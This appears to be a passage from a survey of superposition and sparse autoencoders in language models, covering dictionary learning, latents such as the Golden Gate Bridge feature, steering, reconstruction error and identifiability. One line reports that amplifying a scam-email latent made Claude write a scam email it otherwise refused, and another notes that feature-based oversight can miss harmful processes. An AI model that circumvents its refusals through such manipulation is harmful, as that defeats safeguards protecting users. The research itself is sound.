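Some trained networks compute in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute values of more features than it had hidden neurons, although computing each value separately would take two neurons per feature. When the features were sparse, the network shared neurons among them, and some neurons cancelled the unwanted effects of others.

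A later example of a network that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons turned out to be misleading. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. It had a lower loss than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues found in 2026 that the task's set-up had accidentally included a linear mixture of the features. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared.

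Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the corrected task. With the usual squared error, it handled half the features and dropped the others. When they raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the network spread its neurons over all 100 features, with five to seven for each. To test this explanation, they moved one feature's activation pattern onto the neurons of another. In every pair they tested, the output switched to the second feature. So whether training leads to computation in superposition can depend on the loss, even when the network has the capacity for it.

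### Do language models use superposition?

Superposition is possible and efficient, but this does not prove that language models use it. Vompa writes that we don't know how much they do, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what to generalize from their toy models to real networks. The theorems assume a given number of sparse features with suitable directions. Nobody knows what features a language model has, how many there are or how often they occur together. Researchers have to estimate these from the activations, which introduces errors.

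Evidence for linear features is not by itself evidence for superposition. A model that represented 3,000 features along perpendicular directions in a 4,096-dimensional layer would fully satisfy the linear representation hypothesis without superposition. Superposition, in turn, requires only that some features be directions, not that all of them are. In a 2025 review, Sharkey and colleagues distinguish these two claims and report counterexamples to the stronger one in some models.

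Polysemantic neurons aren't conclusive evidence of superposition either. If a network stores two features in perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though the directions don't overlap. Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that neurons can also become polysemantic in networks with enough neurons to represent every feature separately. Random starting weights sometimes assign several features to the same neuron, and training can leave them there. Researchers still disagree about how far superposition explains the behavior of MLP neurons in language models.

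Model size provides more indirect evidence. Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that if a network stores many features in evenly spread directions, its loss should fall in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in its vectors, because the average squared overlap between random directions is 1/d. In open language models, they found that the loss fell as 1/d to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted power of 1. However, they treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined only the final step, which converts the vector into token scores. The result is therefore weak evidence about the layers in between, and the loss could follow a similar curve for other reasons.

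Finding a feature with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. Hänni and colleagues proved that a suitable random MLP layer, with no training, makes it possible to read whether both features in any pair are present. A probe could therefore detect that a text is both French and about a dog, even if the layer never learned that combination and later layers ignore it.

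## How are sparse features extracted, and what do they look like?

A probe can find only properties that a researcher has already thought to look for, whereas dictionary learning searches unlabeled data for a set of directions such that a few of them add up to each data point. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to Mallat and Zhang, who introduced sparse sums over oversized dictionaries in 1993. In 1996 Olshausen and Field proposed learning the dictionary from the data, in their case natural images. They were modeling the brain, so they decomposed each image into directions and used the weights on those directions to represent the activity of neurons. In work on language models, researchers decompose the activations themselves. Arora and colleagues found in 2018 that the vector of a word with several meanings, such as "tie",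 is close to a weighted sum of vectors for the separate meanings, and that sparse coding can approximately recover those vectors.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer. Its hidden units are the latents (many papers call them "features"), and it usually has many more of them than the activation vector has entries. For an activation vector x, the encoder first computes a raw score for each latent i:

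zᵢ = eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ.

Here eᵢ is a list of weights, b is a vector that stays the same for every input, and cᵢ is an offset. Training sets all three. A threshold function then turns most of the scores into zeros. In the simplest version this is a ReLU, and its output is the latent's strength fᵢ. Finally, the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its strength:

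x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

The directions d₁ to dₙ are the dictionary. The encoder weights eᵢ act as probe vectors.

Training adjusts these numbers on up to billions of activation vectors, while the language model itself stays fixed. The standard loss is

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild each vector from thousands of latents at once. The penalty includes the lengths |dᵢ| because training could otherwise avoid it by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

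The L1 penalty also makes the estimated strengths too small. Suppose a vector is a single direction of length 1 multiplied by a strength of 4. If its latent has strength f, the loss is (4 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 4 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the estimated strength is 3.5, and a feature with a true strength below 0.5 disappears. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, by Cui, Zhang and colleagues, also finds in a theoretical model that standard sparse autoencoders generally shrink or lose features unless the true features are extremely sparse.

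Gao and colleagues removed the penalty by using TopK, a function that keeps the k largest scores and sets all others to zero. The loss is then only the reconstruction error. A drawback is that every token gets exactly k latents, whether it is simple or complicated. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own trained threshold and zeroes any score below it. The penalty then applies to the number of active latents, not their strengths. For raw scores of 5, 2, 0.3 and −1, a ReLU keeps the first three, while TopK with k = 2 and JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 both keep only 5 and 2.

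None of these encoders searches for the best combination of latents, although long-established mathematical methods do. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried several of these methods in *Towards Monosemanticity* but chose sparse autoencoders because they scale more easily to billions of vectors. They also worried that a stronger method could recover features that the language model itself can't extract, because an MLP block can't run a long search.

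### How to judge a dictionary

Researchers usually report three numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active on one activation vector. The variance explained compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation vector x̄:

1 − (average of |x − x̂|²) / (average of |x − x̄|²).

A small error can still make the model's predictions much worse if it lies in a direction that strongly affects them. The third number therefore measures how much the next-token loss rises when researchers replace the activation vector with its reconstruction and run the rest of the model. They often compare this with the loss after replacing the vector with zeros. If the loss is normally 2, rises to 10 with zeros and rises to only 2.4 with the reconstruction, the reconstruction recovers 7.6 of the 8 points, or 95 percent.

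Such percentages can make a reconstruction look better than it is, because the baseline is a model with a zeroed residual stream, which barely works. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations, and it scored 98.2 percent on this measure. But when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

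A dictionary could score perfectly on all three measures and still be useless. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited latents could have one for every point in the space. It would then rebuild each vector exactly from a single latent and reveal nothing about the structure of the activations. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an autoencoder was working and found none they were happy with, so they also had to look at the latents themselves.

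### A model with one layer

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP block. They trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion vectors of neuron activations. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and the team examined one with 4,096 most closely.

One of its latents responds to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent was active. That share rose from 25 percent where the latent was barely active to 98 percent where it was strongly active. No neuron responded to Arabic this specifically. The neuron whose activity correlated most with the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was only a small part.

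The team had picked this latent because Arabic script is easy for a computer to detect. To find out whether typical latents were interpretable, one of the authors rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because a neuron can seem to have one meaning at its strongest but have several at weaker levels. He scored 412 intervals of activation strength from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he couldn't form any hypothesis. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The rater was one person with a stake in the result, but the difference is very large.

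Latents also scored higher than neurons in automated ratings. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a description of each latent from examples, then used only the description to predict how active the latent would be on other tokens. It did the same for neurons, and its predictions were clearly better for latents. Claude also judged from each description whether the latent or neuron made a given next token more likely. It was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These averages exclude 460 latents that were never or almost never active.

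The dictionary of 4,096 latents recovered 79 percent of what the MLP block contributes to the model's predictions. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 latents, recovered 94.5 percent.

Latents in larger dictionaries are also more specific. A dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 had three. One responded mostly to letters in base64 and one to digits. The researchers understood the third only after decoding the strings it responded to, which turned out to contain ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. Because the number of features found depends on the size of the dictionary, it is hard to say how many a model has.

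### A production model

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tested whether the method would work on a model that people used, Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on activations from the residual stream halfway through the model. Each dictionary had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65 percent of the variance.

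Many of the latents respond to a concept in whatever form it appears. One was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It had the highest average activity of all latents on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text.

Another latent responded to errors in code. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero. A third latent was active on functions that add numbers. If a function only called a second function, the latent was active when the second function added, but not when it multiplied.

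To check such descriptions for four latents with straightforward meanings, the team had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about a thousand pieces of text per latent matched the latent's description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Text that activated a latent strongly nearly always matched its description, while text that activated it weakly matched less well. For instance, the Golden Gate Bridge latent is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. Testing whether a latent is active every time its concept appears was much harder, and the team made only basic checks.

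Claude 3 Opus could describe and predict 100 random latents considerably better than 100 random neurons. The latents were not simply copies of neurons. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82 percent of latents had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer.

Directions that lie close together usually have related meanings. The directions for Alcatraz and the Presidio are near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, while those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are farther away. Feature splitting occurred here too. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle-sized one had two, and the largest had eleven.

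A dictionary must be large to have dedicated latents for rare concepts. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the team checked how often a name had to appear in text before a dictionary was more likely than not to have a latent for it. The threshold was slightly below one in N tokens, where N is the number of latents that are ever active. By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion active latents to be likely to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The model could name all the London boroughs, but the team found latents for only about 60 percent of them in the largest dictionary. However, a dictionary can represent a concept without a dedicated latent. For example, it could represent New York City by combining a latent for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York State.

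### Turning latents up and down

The evidence so far is about when latents are active. Researchers test whether latents also affect what a model does by steering, which means choosing a value v for one latent and adding (v − fᵢ)dᵢ to the activation vector while the model runs.

Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when Templeton and colleagues set the latent for the bridge to ten times its highest observed value. Setting the code-error latent to three times its maximum made Claude produce an error message for correct code. Setting it to minus five times its maximum made Claude respond to faulty code with the output that the corrected code would have produced. With the addition latent turned up, Claude calculated that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3, and explained that the function adds its inputs. Turning up a latent for scam emails made Claude write a scam email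 that it otherwise refused to write.

The descriptions were based only on texts that activated the latents, so their success in predicting these effects is evidence for them. But values of three to ten times the maximum never occur in normal use, and *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) notes that steering often breaks the model. An experiment at such extreme values shows that a direction can influence the output, but it doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses that direction.

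Switching a latent off where it is naturally active is better evidence of that. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a text in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", and measured how much each latent contributed to the answer "sad" over "happy". The two latents with the largest effect represented wanting to be alone and sadness. Some of the most active latents had much less effect, including one for the word "alone".

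Researchers can also steer a model without a dictionary, by subtracting its activations on texts without a property from those on texts with it and using the difference as a direction. Templeton and colleagues tried this with the few examples they had used to identify their latents, and in most cases it failed even where the latent worked. But in AxBench, a benchmark from the Stanford NLP Group, even simple baselines steered models better than sparse autoencoders did. A latent's success at steering therefore doesn't show that the model itself uses that latent as a unit.

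### Larger dictionaries and public ones

Gao and colleagues measured how the reconstruction improves as dictionaries grow. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the model, and fitted a formula to the share of variance left unexplained. With 128 active latents and a dictionary of n, it comes to roughly

2.14 × n^(−0.22) + 0.18.

This gives an error of 0.34 with 131,072 latents and 0.23 with 16.8 million, so making the dictionary 128 times as large removes about a third of the error. The constant 0.18 is the error that would remain with an infinitely large dictionary of this kind. Gao and colleagues had not expected this limit, and suggest that the activations may contain noise or another kind of structure.

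The exponent grows with the number of active latents, from 0.13 with 16 to 0.19 with 64. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a similar power law outside GPT-4, for vectors that represent whole scientific abstracts. Its exponents ranged from 0.12 to 0.18, although its formula had no floor.

Many latents in a large dictionary can go unused. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it was never active on 10 million tokens. By that definition, 2 percent of latents were dead in their smallest dictionary and 65 percent in their largest, which left about 12 million working latents out of 34 million. Gao and colleagues reduced the share to 7 percent in their 16-million-latent dictionary. They initialized each latent's encoder weights to equal its direction and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the others miss.

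Larger dictionaries also did better on tests other than reconstruction. Gao and colleagues collected 61 sets of texts labeled for properties such as sentiment or language, and measured how well the best single latent predicted each label. The predictions generally improved with dictionary size and were much better than those from single entries of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, removing a latent affected the scores of relatively few possible next tokens. By their measure, the effect was spread over the equivalent of 10 to 14 percent of the vocabulary, compared with 60 percent for removing an entry of the residual stream.

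Since then, dictionaries have become available for many open models. McDougall and colleagues released sparse autoencoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. The dictionaries have between about 16,000 and a million latents, with target L0 values between 10 and 150. The largest ones cover only the residual stream at four layers of each model. Google DeepMind describes the release as the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab, with over a trillion trained parameters and about 110 petabytes of stored data (*Gemma Scope 2* announcement, 2025). Goodfire has released a dictionary for a larger model, with 70 billion parameters (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*).

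For the largest models, collecting the activations can itself take a lot of computing time. In *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, Goodfire describes collecting them from a trillion-parameter model. A basic set-up that processes 100 tokens per second would need about a year for 3 billion tokens, which is less than half the length of the English Wikipedia. Goodfire therefore adapted software built to serve such models to users, which processes tens of thousands of tokens per second.

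### What a good rating establishes

With millions of latents, people can check only a tiny sample, so most ratings now come from language models. A high rating means that a description predicts a latent's activity on the test texts, so the choice of texts affects how informative the rating is. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" can earn a high score because it covers every case where the latent is active, but it also covers many where the latent is inactive. Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific.

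Gao and colleagues also tried a stricter test. They used simple written patterns to predict how strongly each latent activates, rebuilt the activation vector from these predictions and measured the model's loss. The test penalizes descriptions that are too broad or too narrow, and it counts everything they leave out. In GPT-2 small, the patterns captured more than the effect of pairs of neighbouring tokens, but they were too simple to express most of what a person would call a concept.

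A high rating doesn't show that the model uses the latent, or that the dictionary needed training. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. The advantage over neurons may also be smaller than the early studies suggested. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reaches that conclusion for the parts of MLP blocks.

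By itself, the evidence from ratings and steering supports only the claim that many latents respond to properties people can recognize, and that turning some of them up changes a model's behavior in the way their descriptions predict. When Gao and colleagues looked at random activations instead of the strongest ones, they found that a large fraction did not fit a single meaning, especially in GPT-4.

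## How much do the sparse features leave out?

Even the largest dictionaries leave part of each activation vector unexplained. By Gao and colleagues' formula, the unexplained share is 23 percent for their 16-million-latent dictionary of GPT-4's activations. Whether this matters depends on how strongly the sparse hypothesis is stated.

### Some features, or only features?

The weak form of the hypothesis is that sparse features, each with its own direction, make up some of what a layer stores. The strong form is that they make up all of it. Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind distinguished the two in a 2024 essay, *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, and argued that the evidence supports only the weak form.

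Every convincing latent, such as the ones for Arabic script and the Golden Gate Bridge, is evidence for the weak form, but no number of such latents can establish the strong form, because they don't show what else the activations contain. Smith points out that a network could contain knowledge without having a feature for it. A chess program that always moves its knights legally must in some sense contain the rule for doing so, but that knowledge could be spread over many small mechanisms, with no direction that represents it.

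An overseer who wants to check a model by reading a list of its active features needs the strong form, or something close to it, because a harmful process outside the dictionary would not be on the list.

The strong form predicts that a good enough dictionary could replace a layer's activations with almost no effect on the model. Failure to find such a dictionary is only weak evidence against the strong form, since the method for finding dictionaries could be at fault. Better evidence would be a structure that has an identifiable function in the network but can't be written as a sum of a few directions. Latents that nobody can interpret wouldn't refute the strong form, because a latent could have a definite function without corresponding to anything in the input or output. Smith's example of this is a loop counter in a program.

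### What is in the error?

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Logan Smith and Tegmark (2025) collected about 247,000 activation vectors from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. For each vector x, they computed the error x − x̂, where x̂ is the reconstruction from a public sparse autoencoder. They then tried to predict the error from x with a linear regression, which can use every direction at once, whereas the autoencoder can use only a limited number of active latents.

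The regression explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance of the error vector, depending on the autoencoder, which the paper summarizes as about half. A separate regression that predicted only the squared length of the error explained 70 to 95 percent of the variance in that length, which the abstract gives as over 90 percent. Shi and colleagues caution that the figures for the error vector are averages over its entries, and that entries with little variance count as much as those with a lot. The share of the total variance explained may therefore differ from half.

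Missing features would explain both results. Suppose a dictionary lacks two features with perpendicular directions, whose strengths are 2 and 3 when active. Along those directions, the error is then (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 3) or (2, 3), and a linear map can compute it from the activation vector. The error's squared length is 0, 4, 9 or 13, which in each case equals twice the first entry plus three times the second, so a linear formula can predict the squared length too. Real features overlap and vary in strength, which makes the prediction imperfect.

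Engels and colleagues adopt the weak form of the hypothesis and model the error as a sum:

error = missing features + dense part + error introduced by the autoencoder.

The dense part is anything in the activations, such as noise or some kinds of curved structure, that is not a sum of a few directions. The introduced error arises when the learned features have the wrong directions or strengths.

They call the part of the error that the regression predicts "linear error" and the rest "nonlinear error". They suggest that missing features and the dense part mostly end up in the linear error, and introduced error in the nonlinear error. To check this, they treated an autoencoder's reconstructions as real activations, so that they knew every feature, and added noise to imitate the dense part and the introduced error. Their estimates correlated with the added noise at 0.98 for the dense part and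 0.90 for the introduced error. However, a similar test on sums of random directions did not work, so the method depends on the data resembling real activations.

The two kinds of error behave differently as dictionaries grow. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, the unexplained share of the variance with n latents is roughly

0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317).

If the linear prediction is added to the reconstruction, about 0.122 remains unexplained at every dictionary size. These two fits give the following breakdown.

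| Latents | Total unexplained | Linear error that shrinks with size | Linear error that remains | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 25.1% | 6.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9% | 3.3% | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 18.6% | 0% | 6.4% | 12.2% |

Larger dictionaries seem to pick up missing features, while the nonlinear error stays the same. They also reconstruct the same tokens poorly as smaller ones do. In some other layers, however, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew. It also fell when more latents could be active.

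Engels and colleagues then trained new sparse autoencoders on each kind of error. The one for the nonlinear error left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on automated ratings of interpretability. These differences are modest, but they fit the idea that the nonlinear error contains fewer features left to learn. Leaving out the nonlinear error still hurts the language model's predictions, because adding either kind of error back to the reconstruction improved them roughly in proportion to the size of the error added.

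### Small losses, large amounts of compute

Loss recovered is the usual measure of how much worse the model gets without the part the features leave out, which can't be read off the share of unexplained variance. In the earlier example it was 95 percent, because the loss was 2 normally, 2.4 with the reconstruction and 10 with zeros.

That sounds close to perfect, but language models get most of their improvement in loss early in training, and each later gain takes far more compute. Suppose the loss is proportional to training compute to the power −0.05, so that ten times the compute lowers it by 11 percent. A model with a loss of 2.4 then corresponds to one trained with less compute than the original by a factor of

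(2.4 / 2)^(1/0.05) = 1.2²⁰ ≈ 38.

Even if the reconstruction recovered 99 percent of the loss, for a loss of 2.08, the equivalent model would have had less than half the compute. The factor also depends on the starting loss, and the same rise of 0.4 from a loss of 4 would correspond to a factor of only 7. Because a small rise in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute, GPT-4's reconstruction could recover 98.2 percent of the loss and still match a model trained with only a tenth of the compute.

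Converting loss into compute requires a reliable curve of loss against compute for the model, and many papers don't give the necessary figures. Percentages from different papers may not be comparable, because some researchers use zeros as the baseline and others use the average activation, as Shi and colleagues note. A result equivalent to a tenth of the compute doesn't mean that nine tenths of the features are missing, because a few errors could disturb many later computations. Gurnee found in 2024 that reconstruction errors raised the loss more than random changes of the same length. Engels and colleagues report that this difference disappeared in follow-up studies that used changes from one real activation toward another as the comparison.

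More recent work on large models often measures what is missing in other ways. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Ameisen and colleagues traced the paths of influence from input to output in an 18-layer model, weighting them by strength. The study used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate what an MLP block computes instead of rebuilding its activations. With 10 million latents that could each write to several layers, 39 percent of the weighted influence passed through error terms, the parts of the activations that the latents did not explain. The figure was 63 percent for separate transcoders of the same total size. In a related study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues judged that tracing influence in this way gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

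The part of the activations that matters most for behavior can also be a small share of the variance. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues computed directions along which changing the activations makes a model more likely to produce a given word, now or later. They approximated each concept's vector with 16 of these directions, which typically captured only 6 to 7 percent of its variance. In a task where the model had to name a member of a category, they replaced this part of one concept's vector with the corresponding part of another's. The second concept then appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials, but in only 5 percent when they swapped the remainder instead. Shi and colleagues, who summarize the study, know of no independent replication. If the result holds up, a dictionary that explains 80 percent of the variance could capture nearly everything that affects the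 output in such a task, or miss most of it.

### Do the latents make better detectors?

Using latents to build detectors tests them without having to decide how to score a reconstruction. If latents correspond to the concepts a model uses, a detector built on a few of them should need little data and should not rely on irrelevant patterns. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 sets of texts with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical.

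For each set, they took the activation vector of the last token in Gemma 2 9B, selected the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on them. As baselines, they applied five standard methods, including logistic regression, to the activation vectors themselves. They measured each detector by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

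For each of 113 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues tried all the available methods and kept the one that did best on validation data. When the options included the latents, this procedure chose them for 14 datasets, and average performance on new data was slightly lower than without them.

The researchers had expected the latents to help under harder conditions, but the latents gave no meaningful average improvement with as few as two training examples, with one class making up as little as 5 percent of the data, or with up to half of the labels flipped at random. On eight datasets where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, the latents often did worse than logistic regression. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French translations of the texts, where it was inactive on the translated phrase.

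Some studies have reached more favorable conclusions, partly because of their choice of baselines. When Kantamneni and colleagues used each latent's maximum over all tokens, the latents beat last-token baselines on 19.6 percent of the sets tested, up from 2.2 percent with last-token latents. The rate fell to 8.7 percent when they added a baseline that also used all tokens and learned which ones to weight most. Gallifant and colleagues had reported better results for latents in 2025, but only against single-token baselines. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a 2026 survey, warns against attributing the whole disagreement to baselines, because the studies also differ in their classifiers and in how they select latents.

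Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025. Lewis Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, testing on a different kind of prompt from those used in training. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which performed very well and took little compute. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

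Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, objects that such evaluations mostly use clean labels and familiar kinds of text, and so may underrate latents for real applications. This applies less to Kantamneni and colleagues, who tested noisy labels and unfamiliar texts. They raise a better objection themselves, which is that even the true features might give only a slight advantage over an ordinary probe. Doing worse than a probe is therefore a reason not to use latents as detectors, but only weak evidence about what the activations consist of.

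### The 2026 reply on steering

*AxBench* compared ways of steering Gemma 2 models to bring a given concept into their answers. Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, and sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. In the most direct reply to the negative results, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that many of the latents in that comparison had poor labels.

Jørgensen and Hansen took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by topic. They matched a latent to a tag such as "baseball" if the latent was active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely active in other posts. After removing rare tags and latents with little direct effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches per forum. They chose the steering strength separately for each latent, whereas *AxBench* used one strength for all.

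A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. In one example, the researchers amplified a latent for alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French. The steered model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning to drink responsibly. With ratings of 1, 2 and 2, this answer scored 3/(1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5.

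For several forums, the latents did about as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. They did worse than prompting, although Jørgensen and Hansen consider that comparison somewhat unfair because the model was trained to follow prompts. Randomly chosen latents, with their official labels from the public database Neuronpedia, scored about as poorly as in the original benchmark. The latents that Jørgensen and Hansen had selected steered better than random ones even with their Neuronpedia labels, so the labels were not the only problem. But the method did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

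The reply is good evidence for the weak form of the hypothesis, because latents matched to topics only by when they were active also brought those topics into the model's answers. It has little bearing on the strong form, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches. They showed that some latents work well, but not how many concepts lack such a latent.

### A weak method or a dense network?

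A large reconstruction error could mean that sparse autoencoders are bad at finding sparse features, that the activations contain something else, or both. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) isolates the first cause by generating artificial activations that consist entirely of sparse features. The best sparse autoencoder detected the known features with an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Linear probes trained on the correct answers reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. Sparse autoencoders can therefore perform worse than probes even when the strong form is true by construction.

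Board games allow a similar check on trained networks, because the state of the board is known. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues of a transformer trained on records of chess games. On a score for how well single latents identify properties of the board, the best dictionaries reached 0.48, compared with 0.98 for linear probes. The network therefore represented the information linearly, but the dictionaries failed to isolate much of it. The test needs the probes as a reference because a dictionary can also miss a property that the network barely represents. The probes did less well on 6 of 15 concepts of chess strategy, and the dictionaries did worst on those same concepts.

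Another approach is to improve one part of the method and see which errors shrink. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries but replaced the encoder with a step-by-step search for the best combination of latents. The total unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5 percent. When they extrapolated to dictionaries of unlimited size, the floor fell from 18.6 to 13.6 percent, but the nonlinear error fell only from 12.2 to 11.7 percent. So the encoder may cause most of the linear error that seemed permanent, but not the nonlinear error. The search used the old directions, so the experiment didn't test whether better directions would reduce the nonlinear error.

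There is also some evidence for dense structure. Gao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on random noise with as many dimensions as real activations. The error fell with dictionary size to the power −0.04, compared with −0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small, as Shi and colleagues report. If activations contain a noise-like component, larger dictionaries would barely reduce the error from it, and the total error would appear to have a floor. But an error that the autoencoder introduces at every dictionary size would look the same, so the floor alone is not enough to tell the two apart.

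Engels and colleagues suggest giving the autoencoder a small extra channel whose directions can all be active at once. If a few dozen such directions removed most of the floor for real activations, but made little difference on artificial sparse data with the same variances, that would suggest the network has dense structure. A negative result would be less informative, because a narrow channel cannot capture dense structure spread over thousands of directions. To count against the strong form, the dense part would also have to affect the model's output. Researchers could test this by swapping the dense part between two inputs, leaving the sparse part alone, and checking whether the model's answer changes.

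## Are the extracted features in the network or made by the method?

A sparse autoencoder returns a dictionary whatever data it is trained on. Even if that dictionary reconstructs the activations well and people can describe its latents, it could be one of many equally good ways to decompose the same vectors. Statisticians call a decomposition identifiable if the data determine it, in which case two careful attempts to find it should agree.

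### When is the dictionary unique?

Sometimes no amount of data is enough to identify the individual features. If two features always occur together with strengths in the same ratio, only their sum appears in the activations, and a single direction for the pair reconstructs every vector as well as two separate directions would. A uniqueness theorem therefore has to assume that features occur in varied combinations. It also has to assume that different sparse sums give different vectors, unlike the dark red and the salmon in the earlier example.

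Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that the dictionary of features is unique under three assumptions: each activation vector is an exact sum of at most K out of M features, every group of K features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, and no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary of M directions can rebuild every vector with at most K active at a time, and no dictionary of any size can do it with fewer than K. A dictionary with fewer than M directions needs at least 2K active ones for some vectors. They call the features in this dictionary atomic.

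Their informal example is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree" for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, this person needs a second invented word, "nosidewalk", which removes the sidewalk. This vocabulary is no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk", and describing a lone tree now takes two words.

Real dictionaries don't rebuild vectors exactly. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves a version that tolerates small errors. It again requires varied combinations, and the active latents of any two inputs, taken together, must have nearly perpendicular directions. Two autoencoders that meet these conditions with small reconstruction errors must have nearly the same directions and strengths, and the differences shrink to zero as the errors do.

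They also prove that agreement on the directions doesn't guarantee agreement on which latents are active. For example, a dictionary could contain one direction for French, one for legal text and one for the sum of the two. Two encoders with this dictionary could then encode the vector for a French contract differently, one with the first two latents and the other with only the third.

### When does training find it?

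Even if a unique dictionary exists, an autoencoder may fail to find it. Cui and colleagues prove that standard sparse autoencoders generally fail. Their theorem covers a simple version whose encoder weights equal its directions and which has no offsets or L1 penalty. In one of their examples, three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have strengths of 0.5, 1 and 0.8. The activation vector is their weighted sum, (0.5, 0.2), and the three latents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, which is the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third appears to be absent.

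"Extremely sparse" in the theorem means that nearly every nonzero vector contains a single feature. Nothing then cancels, and the autoencoder recovers every feature.

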